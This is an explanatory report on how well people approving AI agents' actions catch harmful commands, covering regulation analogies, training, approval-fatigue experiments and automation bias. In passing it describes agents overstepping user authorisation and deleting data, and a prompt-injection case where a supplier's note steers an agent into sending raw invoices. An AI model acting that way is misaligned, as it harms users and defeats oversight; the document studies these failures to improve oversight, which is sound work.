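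Suppose a delivery company flies 40 drones along routes planned by software. Under Part 107, the FAA can ask whether the person in charge of each flight holds a certificate. Under Part 108, it would ask whether the company had trained its coordinators properly and had a supervisor responsible for the whole operation. A company that trained its coordinators badly could lose its permission to fly.

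The FAA justifies the change largely on the grounds that it expects these drones to fly themselves with little or no manual control, so piloting skill matters less and the company's equipment and procedures matter more. CSIS adds that the change better reflects how companies already manage their drone programmes. Both points apply to an office that uses AI agents, where the employer usually controls the agent's access and the approver's workload.

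A reasonable objection to the argument from automation is that when software handles the routine work, a person's remaining task is to recognise the rare case where the software is wrong, which may demand more skill than flying did. But the Part 107 test would not measure that skill very well, so the objection supports a better test for coordinators more than it supports keeping the old one.

The proposal's safety requirements become stricter as the danger to people on the ground increases, so a flight over a crowd must meet tougher conditions than one over open country. Rules for AI agents could likewise base an approver's training on the damage that a bad command could do.

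Making companies responsible works only if someone inspects them, because a company that designs its own course and decides who passes has an obvious reason to keep the course short. CSIS warns that routine long-range flights without enough inspectors, maintenance standards or enforcement powers could undermine public confidence. An individual certificate is easier to check because an inspector can ask to see it.

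Part 108 is still only a proposal. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that Congress had given the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. On 8 December, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the agency had missed the deadline. The rule had been under White House review since 10 July. The main dispute in Ryan's reports is over when crewed aircraft must give way to drones, and neither report mentions opposition to dropping the pilot's certificate. The final rule could still change that provision, and Part 107 remains in force meanwhile.

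### Doctors who decide on insurance claims

California relies on existing professional licences to control automated decisions about health insurance. Insurers often refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary, and some use software to help them decide. SB 1120, a state law in force since January 2025, forbids the software to deny, delay or modify care on that ground and requires a licensed physician or other licensed health professional to make the decision.

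Under SB 1120, the clinician must be both licensed and competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues in the case. A licensed skin specialist might therefore be the wrong person to refuse heart surgery. The clinician must also consider the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law does not require the clinician to learn how the software tends to fail, so it leaves that training to the insurer.

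A case from before the law shows that a licence guarantees little by itself. ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, reported in March 2023 that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to check the diagnosis on a claim against a list of diagnoses for which it would cover a given test or procedure. The system set aside the mismatches, and a company doctor then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, according to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

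At that rate, all 300,000 decisions took about 100 hours. At three minutes per file, they would have taken 15,000 hours, which is more than 40 doctors working full time for the two months. That workload probably explains the practice better than a lack of medical knowledge does.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process sped up payment for routine procedures and used simple code matching, not AI. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from getting care. Patients could still face a bill, though.

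The 1.2-second figure is strong evidence that doctors did not review the claims individually, though it does not show how many denials were wrong. If the codes correctly identified claims that the policy excluded, most of the denials may have been correct. But the only reason to involve a doctor is to catch exceptions, and a doctor working at that speed could not have caught them.

SB 1120 makes a 1.2-second review harder to defend when a denial depends on medical necessity, because nobody can consider a patient's history in that time. But the law sets no minimum time per case and no limit on cases per doctor.

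Reserving decisions for a licensed profession is practical because the exams, the register and the disciplinary body already exist. It could work for agents that draft prescriptions or prepare court filings. But many of the commands that agents propose, such as deleting expired trial accounts, fall outside any licensed profession.

### What newer AI guidance says about training

General rules and proposals about AI tend to require training without setting a level of skill that trainees must reach. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on how US federal agencies should use AI. It required agencies to give people who operate "high-impact" AI enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety.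 Agencies also had to repeat the training periodically and tailor it to the system.

The memorandum requires "assessment," so each agency has to check what its staff can do as well as brief them, but it can choose how to check. The memorandum applies to federal agencies and places no duty on a private company whose employees approve an AI agent's commands.

A California bill, SB 833, covers work closer to the approver's job. It would require people to monitor AI in critical infrastructure in real time and approve its actions before it carries them out. The 2025 version applied to state agencies and required the state's technology department to develop specialised training for the overseers. A public body would decide what approvers learn, whereas under the DMV's rules each manufacturer writes its own course. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes the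 bill as a legislative proposal, so it should not count as an existing duty.

Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, argues that laws of this kind require a human to be present without ensuring that the human can oversee anything. Training usually shows people how to use a working system, and Htin wants them to practise with a failing one as well. A hospital, for example, would run simulations in which its diagnostic software invents a finding. Htin points to a precedent in US railway rules, which require training on the limits of automated train control so that staff don't rely on it too heavily.

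Htin's main example is the crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 in 2021. The system that controlled engine thrust malfunctioned, and the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. Airline pilots hold one of the most demanding licences in any industry, but Htin concludes that these pilots needed drills on the specific symptom of uneven thrust. The accident shows that a general qualification can leave out a critical failure, though one accident cannot show that such drills work.

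Singapore has gone furthest in writing guidance specifically for AI agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to decide in advance which steps need human approval, such as irreversible actions. It also suggests training overseers to recognise common failures and regularly auditing whether their oversight still works. The framework is voluntary and does not call for an exam or a licence.

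The advice on audits may be the most useful part, because an audit could catch a lapse that develops after someone qualifies. The DMV's rules require an assessment before a remote assistant starts a type of work, but someone who passes may be approving everything months later.

### Which model fits an office worker?

An individual permit like California's for remote drivers would poorly suit office workers who approve an agent's actions, such as an employee who decides whether it may delete records from the customer database. Remote drivers are few, work for manufacturers the state already supervises, and have driving records it can check. Office approvers are far more numerous and have no comparable record. The DMV decided that permits were too burdensome even for remote assistants, and requiring them in every office that uses an agent would be much more burdensome.

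A professional licence would help with some prompts. For example, a company could reasonably require a qualified accountant to approve unusual payments. It could not rely on a licence for prompts about the database, so it would have to decide for itself what counts as knowing the records well enough.

The rule for remote assistants is a better fit. The employer would train people for specific types of request, assess them and keep a list of who may approve what. The software could then send each prompt to someone listed for that type of request. This would cost much less than a licensing system and would put the duty on the organisation that controls the workload. The employer would have to send the course outline to someone outside the company, such as a regulator, an insurer or a large client, for the scheme to be more than a formality.

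The DMV could treat remote assistants leniently partly because the car keeps control of the driving throughout. If an assistant gives poor advice, the car may still brake for a pedestrian. An agent's command to delete records may have no such protection, in which case the records are gone once the approver says yes. An approver whose company keeps a tested backup is in roughly the same position as a remote assistant. Without a backup, the approver is closer to a remote driver, and the case for an outside check on their competence is much stronger.

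Employer certification would still not cover people like Grigorev, who run agents on their own projects. In aviation, by contrast, Part 107 requires someone who runs a drone business alone to pass the same written test as a large company's pilot. The FAA can demand this because it controls the airspace where drones fly. No agency has similar control over the commands that people run on their own computers.

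## How often do people catch a harmful action before approving it?

In an experiment with 1,053 people, only about one in seven refused a clearly dangerous command. In smaller studies, where bad requests came up often, people stopped between 45% and 76% of them. The gap suggests that many people can recognise a dangerous action but don't look for one because they don't expect it. If so, a course that only teaches people to recognise dangerous actions may change little.

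### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the large experiment in August 2026, as it prepared to make its automated check the default in Claude Code. It hired testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment, where they answered approval prompts as they appeared. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

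The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 of them (89%). Chance could shift the testers' figure by about two percentage points either way. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, which is enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
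| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Their mistakes overlapped with the check's, so adding a person to the check would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937. The 800 commands in the lower left are those that the check blocked and testers approved. When Claude Code's check has blocked several actions and returns control to the user, the user has to judge this kind of command. Unlike the testers, the user would at least know that the check had blocked it.

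People also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, though Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to make the swap. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start, which would explain some of the drop without fatigue.

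Even so, testers late in a session refused an obviously dangerous command only 5% of the time, hardly more often than Claude Code users refuse permission prompts in general (3%). If both figures described the same people, their sensitivity (d′) would have fallen from about 0.93 to 0.24, where 0 means they could not tell dangerous commands from harmless ones.

### Why the result describes ordinary approval

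The testers were working in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so approving a deletion might have seemed reasonable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. People might therefore refuse more often on their own machines. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful, and the experiment cannot show which effect was stronger.

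Anthropic did not tell the testers which behaviour it was measuring. That was the right choice for studying habits, since a warning would have changed them, but it also meant that nobody in the study had the job of catching dangerous commands. Anthropic reports no comparison group that received training, a warning or extra time. A chart caption describes the testers as "paid developers", so they could presumably read a command, but the published results don't separate experienced developers from beginners. The 13.6% is a baseline that a training programme would have to beat, but we can infer very little from it about how well a qualified approver could do.

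The published results also give no false alarm rate for the testers, so some of the refusals may reflect general suspicion.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it was about to replace most prompts with its own product. The day after publication, the software developer Simon Willison accepted that the check does better than people who have to approve actions constantly, but noted that it still misses 11% of the commands. He also asked for more independent confirmation of a separate claim about attacks that hide instructions in what the agent reads.

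Anthropic was more cautious about careful reviewers in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The post reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. It describes switching to the check as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Anthropic has not published a catch rate for such reviewers, so its data can't show whether they do better than the check.

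### When harmful requests are common

Harmful or unauthorised requests were far more common in three other studies from 2026, in which people had to approve or refuse an agent's actions.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people who did not work in software. One group of 34 approved or refused each of 18 actions in an agent's simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The group blocked 59.6% of these and refused about 6% of the actions the task required, spending roughly eight seconds on each decision.

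Not all of those seven actions were harmful. Most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that call, the group's catch rate was about 68%. But 12 of the 34 people let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. In one example, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so an ordinary prompt gives the approver no sign that the request is unsafe.

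With an ordinary prompt like that, volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests and 8% of safe ones. Another group also saw the user's original restriction, the file's history and a sentence describing what sending the file would do. They refused 76% of unsafe requests and 14% of safe ones. They were more suspicious overall, but also better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones (d′ was about 1.77, compared with 1.26 for the ordinary prompt). Each group had only 20 people, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

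The developer Alex Wauters collected 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve a coding agent's commands against the clock (*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, 2026). The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, but some of that success came from refusing too many commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

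| Study | Who decided | Share of requests that were harmful or unauthorised | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers in coding sessions | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Volunteers from social media | 50% | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | People outside the software industry | 39% | 59.6% |
| Wauters | Players of an online game | About 34% | About two-thirds |
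| Hossain and colleagues, consequences shown | Volunteers from social media | 50% | 76% |

The game offers the closest comparison with Anthropic's experiment. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases everything on a computer, while Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of commands that the company considered clearly dangerous. The players were volunteers who knew that threats were coming, and many probably knew a good deal about software. Still, knowledge alone probably doesn't explain a gap that wide. More likely, Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task and had stopped thinking about whether to approve each command.

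None of these studies varied only how often harmful requests appeared, so they cannot show how much of the difference comes from rarity. Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies do this, and warn that professional reviewers who seldom see a violation may behave differently from their volunteers. Until someone runs that experiment, employers should not expect the higher catch rates in the table to carry over to ordinary work.

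### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, but even a perfect approver would approve nearly everything when harmful requests are rare.

Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, so they are clearly willing to say no to the agent. A plan describes an approach in ordinary language, and the user usually has an opinion about it, whereas a command comes up in the middle of the work, is often in code, and covers one small step. People seem to check whether the agent is taking the approach they want much more than whether its next step is safe.

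*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they intervened while an agent was working. About 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, while 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Both comparisons also have an innocent explanation. Plans need changing far more often than commands are dangerous, and people may reject a plan just to ask for a better one. A high rejection rate also doesn't show that people notice danger in plans. Grigorev, for example, saw his agent's destructive plan beforehand and thought it looked logical.

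### Harm in real sessions

Many harmful actions never reach an approver. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31, including some of the same cases. For example, a prompt to run a setup script doesn't show what the script will do.

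This complicates Anthropic's other evidence, which comes from real use. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check.

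Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand, and users who follow that advice put their most dangerous work in the manual group. That group would then contain more serious harm even if approvers did their job well. The groups probably differ in experience too. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports Anthropic's usage figures, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%.

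The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so nobody can work out how often each mode leads to harm without knowing how many sessions were flagged. As an invented example, suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 automatic ones. At Anthropic's rates, about 6 of the manual sessions and 7 of the automatic ones would contain serious harm, so automatic mode would have slightly more sessions with serious harm despite its lower percentage.

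People don't see every command in a session with manual approval, because the broad rules that users write for themselves still apply. The automated check sets those rules aside. Some of the harm in the manual group may therefore have come from commands that nobody was asked about. The comparison is a reasonable argument against manual approval as people now use it, but it is weak evidence about how well people judge the prompts they do read.

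### What developers do besides clicking approve

The 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed put in most of their effort before and after the agent worked. Some kept a file of standing instructions or a list of things the agent must never delete. They broke large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately, and a few wrote the hardest part of the code themselves so the agent would follow their approach. For company software, they usually gave the agent tasks that took it a minute or less.

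The developers could review results thoroughly when it mattered. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Each correction required another review because the agent might have changed something else.

So they took shortcuts. They accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although tests can miss defects, and they skimmed summaries for anything odd. One person gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed, but agents that make the same mistakes can agree on a wrong answer.

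The 17 people interviewed were experienced, heavy users of agents, and 12 of them worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The interviews took place in mid-2025, when agents mostly handled shorter jobs. People supervising agents that run for hours may need to watch them more closely, and some experienced users seem to step in more often. Interruptions rose from about 5% of work steps among new users to about 9% among experienced ones, according to figures in The Decoder.

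Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to review its actions more carefully than other developers do. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among other developers, and the difference could be due to chance. An employer who chose approvers for their record as code reviewers might therefore get very little extra scrutiny of the agent's actions.

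In one survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. These self-reports from a single survey don't show that knowledge makes people careless, but they give employers little reason to expect much from a briefing that only describes past accidents.

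In Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, developers tended to trust the agent on unfamiliar work because they could not check it, which suggests that knowledge of the work itself might matter more there. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit".

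## Does training or expertise help people catch AI errors?

People who are good at the underlying work catch more AI errors, and practice with a system that sometimes fails seems to help too. The evidence that general courses about AI help is much weaker. Written warnings have worked in some experiments and hardly at all in others.

An employer could describe four quite different things as training. Skill in the task is the ability to do the work without the agent, while AI literacy is general knowledge about AI. A warning only tells people that a system makes mistakes. Practice with feedback lets people encounter those mistakes and shows them which ones they missed.

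### Skill in the task

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent wrote its code directly into the file, and participants had to get it past automatic checks before submitting it. In two of the tasks, the code passed the checks but broke a stated requirement. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, which gave them a reason to look further.

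Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there was a result. Beginners fixed 16.7% of theirs, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The trend is more trustworthy than the exact figures, because participants rated their own skill and there were only six beginners (roughly two fixes in 12 attempts) and seven advanced programmers (roughly eight in 14). People who often handed long jobs to an AI agent were not detectably better at finding its mistakes than people who rarely did.

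In one task, the agent wrote code to calculate a member's balance, but the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants made some kind of extra check in 65 of the 71 cases. But in 23 cases their only check was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own work, and in five they tested for a problem the code didn't have. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

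People rarely knew they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained (79%), participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer would therefore have learned very little by asking them whether they felt competent to review the agent's code.

Professionals in other fields also do better with experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had supplied the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to establish trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared radiography students with qualified radiographers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online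 on questions about tutoring.

| Source | What the figure measures | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defects fixed | 16.7% | 57.1% |
| *Augmentation or erosion?* | Mammograms rated correctly despite wrong advice | 19.8% | 45.5% |
| *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* | Fall in accuracy when the AI was wrong | 9.6% | 4.3% |
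| *AI Knows Best?* | Questions answered wrongly when the AI's label was wrong | 75.5% | 66.0% |

The more experienced group did better in every comparison, but never well enough to make its review a reliable safeguard. Even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's advice was wrong. When the advice was right, the least and most experienced radiologists scored almost the same, 79.7% and 82.3%, so an employer who saw only those cases could not have told them apart.

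Smaller differences in training may matter too. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* simulated breast-cancer assessment and found that trainee radiologists at the higher of two training levels had about a tenth of the odds of automation bias of those at the lower level. That estimate is based on only 20 trainees, and the researchers want larger studies to confirm it.

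None of these comparisons shows that a course would produce the same benefit. The researchers did not assign anyone to become an advanced programmer or a senior radiologist, and people who reach that level may differ in other ways, such as being more careful. Skill of this kind also takes years to build, so an afternoon course cannot provide it. For employers, the findings are mostly useful for choosing approvers. For example, a database administrator is a better approver for deletions than a colleague from marketing.

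### Experts who can work out the right answer

An expert may also be able to work out the right answer but not insist on it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. In the harsh version, four were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

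When the teachers were shown a mark that was too harsh and labelled as a colleague's, their own marks were on average about 1.4 points away from the fair one. Labelling the harsh mark as an AI's widened that gap by 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. When the mark was too generous, the AI label made no significant difference.

A gap of 0.3 points is fairly small on a ten-point scale, and most of the error occurred regardless of the label. Teachers seem to have stayed close to the first number they saw. But checking the mark was very easy, since anyone could count the correct answers, and the label cannot have made the fair mark harder to work out. It seems to have made teachers less willing to overrule the mark they were shown, and more knowledge of the subject would not fix that.

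The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a master's or doctorate, taught humanities, or were confident with technology. It was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those with only a first degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues caution that the estimates for some of these groups overlap. The results don't establish that confidence with technology makes people defer. But they give employers a reason to hesitate before making the office's most enthusiastic AI user its approver, especially since experience with agents did not help the programmers either.

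Teachers who left the harsh mark mostly unchanged tended to think the AI was a capable grader. In an article from Monash Business School, Megalokonomou suggests that people see strictness as a sign of competence and trust leniency less. But the teachers gave these opinions after seeing the mark and choosing their own, so they may partly have been justifying their choices.

### General AI literacy

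In theory, a person who understands how AI systems fail should be harder to mislead. The most directly relevant trial involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on what AI language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the six patients.

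Doctors offered sound suggestions from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed suggestions scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. These averages include three patients for whom both groups were offered sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the doctors offered flawed advice scored about 62% on the other three. Some doctors may never have read the errors, because only about 70% in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

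The researchers found that automation bias persisted after 20 hours of training, but they couldn't tell whether the course had reduced it, because both groups had taken the course and only the advice differed. To find out, they would also have needed to give the same flawed advice to doctors who had not taken the course. If those doctors had scored lower than the trained doctors' 73%, that would have suggested that the course helped.

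The result should still lower expectations of shorter courses. Few employers will give approvers 20 hours of instruction. If doctors, who are used to questioning evidence, still show some bias after that much training, an hour of slides is unlikely to remove it in approvers.

Studies with a comparison group give mixed results, partly because they measure different things. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people learned about AI by playing the part of a language model in training, while 133 others did a different activity. The first group rated its own AI literacy higher afterwards, at 55.2 compared with 51.4. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, possibly because both activities discussed AI's limitations. Neither measure shows whether anyone would catch a wrong answer, and neither would a satisfaction survey that an employer used to evaluate a course.

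*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) measured how accurately participants ranked items in a survival exercise with help from an AI assistant. An AI literacy lesson had no significant effect on the accuracy of their final rankings, but their accuracy before consulting the assistant did predict it. Their initial accuracy also predicted the quality of the advice, because the assistant's suggestions were worse when they repeated more of the user's mistakes. Skill in the task may therefore improve both the answers people start with and the help they get.

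Results from education are mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task. It also cites a 2025 preprint by Aru and colleagues, in which a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. Both results can hold because a student can learn to ask better questions and still believe a wrong answer.

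AI literacy may matter more in combination with other factors, such as professional experience. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and concluded that an AI system's explanations of its output can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. A course might help such people read an agent's explanations more sceptically. But the reviewers saw more promise in getting people to put effort into checking, which they found reduces complacency about wrong recommendations.

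These findings suggest a weakness in Article 4 of the EU AI Act, because an employer could meet its AI literacy duty with a course that no one has shown to improve approval decisions.

### Warnings

A warning takes almost no effort to give, so even a small benefit would make it worthwhile. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people without medical training sorted pictures of tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An "AI" suggested an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all with the same mix of colours.

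In the first experiment, with 175 students, the researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and told a further group nothing about accuracy. On samples where the AI was wrong, the group told "20% wrong" made errors 13% of the time, compared with 20% for the group told "80% correct" and 29% for the group told nothing. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance. Where the AI was right, the group told "20% wrong" did just as well as the others, so the warning did not simply make people reject the AI's recommendations.

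The second experiment tested a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. Among 198 people recruited online, error rates on the flawed recommendations were about 17% with the warning and 30% without it.

The same warning had much less effect in a third experiment with 243 people. The error rate on flawed recommendations was 32% for those who received the warning and 35% for those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A group that worked without AI made errors on 4% of the same kind of sample. Nearly everyone could do the task, but the AI's advice led many of them to make errors they would otherwise have avoided.

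The warning may have had some effect later. After the researchers switched the AI off, unwarned participants kept making its characteristic mistake, with an error rate of 24%, compared with 6% among people who had never used the AI. Warned participants had an error rate of 15%, which did not differ significantly from that of people who had never used it. Vicente and Matute conclude that a warning offers some protection against picking up an AI's bias, but that reliable protection may require something more extensive or more noticeable.

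Lack of information can't fully explain these errors. In the first experiment, participants who had heard nothing about the AI's accuracy later estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. Yet they made more errors than anyone else on the samples where the AI was wrong. An approver could likewise know that agents sometimes delete the wrong records and still approve a mistaken deletion.

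Megalokonomou draws a similar conclusion from the teachers' marks. "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong," she told Monash Business School, arguing that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. Her team is developing a course for teachers based on this idea but has not yet published results.

### Practice with a system that fails

Engineers who study automation have tested this kind of practice on a simulated spacecraft. The operator monitors the life-support system, while an automated aid sounds an alarm when something breaks and suggests a diagnosis. The operator can check the aid against readings such as tank levels and gas flows, but has to click to see each one, and it disappears after ten seconds. The operator also has other tasks, so checking everything is tedious, as it is for someone with a queue of approval prompts.

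Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained 24 engineering students on this simulator. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid then worked perfectly throughout training for half the students, but failed to report two of the ten faults for the other half. The experimenter went over the results with this second group after each 20-minute session.

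The real test lasted 100 minutes. The aid worked correctly for the first nine faults but gave no alert for the tenth. That fault was missed by 80% of the students who had received only the warning, compared with 18.2% of those who had practised with failures. The practised students also looked up more readings while everything seemed normal, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22.2% of the warned group and 18.2% of the practised group overlooked it, so the difference had almost disappeared. The warned students had presumably learned from the first failure what the others had learned in training. Their mistake did no harm in a simulator, but an approver might learn the same lesson by losing a live database.

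Practice with missed alarms did not help students catch a different kind of failure, a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of all the students accepted it, with hardly any difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. If the same is true of AI agents, an approver who has practised on reckless deletions may be no better at noticing an email that sends customer data to the wrong person.

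These experiments were small. The 2008 study had 23 students after one was excluded for not following the instructions, and the difference between 80% and 18.2% is based on about ten people in each group. Participants were tested on the same day they practiced. The results cover missed faults and accepted errors but not how often people intervened needlessly, so some of the benefit could have come from general suspicion.

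*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested 88 engineering students on a later version of the simulator. Every student first practised finding faults without the aid and had to pass a test of that skill. The researchers then warned them all that the aid was not perfect. Half of them saw it make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session, and all of them faced one at the end.

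Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). The early failure happened during the work itself, so this is evidence for experiencing failures more than for any particular course. The result also bears on certification, because all nine had recently proved that they could diagnose faults themselves and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

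The benefit may not have lasted. Among students who saw five correct diagnoses before the final failure, six of the 22 who had not seen an earlier failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with none of the 22 who had. Among those who saw 20 correct diagnoses first, the figures were three of 22 and two of 22. These numbers are too small to show that the effect wore off, but they give little reason to assume that it persists, and an approver might see 2,000 harmless requests between two harmful ones.

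A study of programmers by Dissanayake and colleagues gives a similar hint. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

Some people look at the right evidence and still accept a wrong answer. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, five had called up every reading needed to show that it was false. Four of those five seem to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in. Requiring approvers to open the list of affected records before approving a deletion would not help someone who reads the list that way. Making them write down how many records they expect before they open the list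 might help, though none of these experiments tested that.

### What feedback adds

Dissanayake's participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out before they began the next three. They fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. The share who made some extra check stayed at about 91%, but participants became better at understanding what their checks showed. In the first round, 15 participants produced output that exposed the defect and 11 of them recognised it. In the second, 20 produced such output and 19 of them recognised it.

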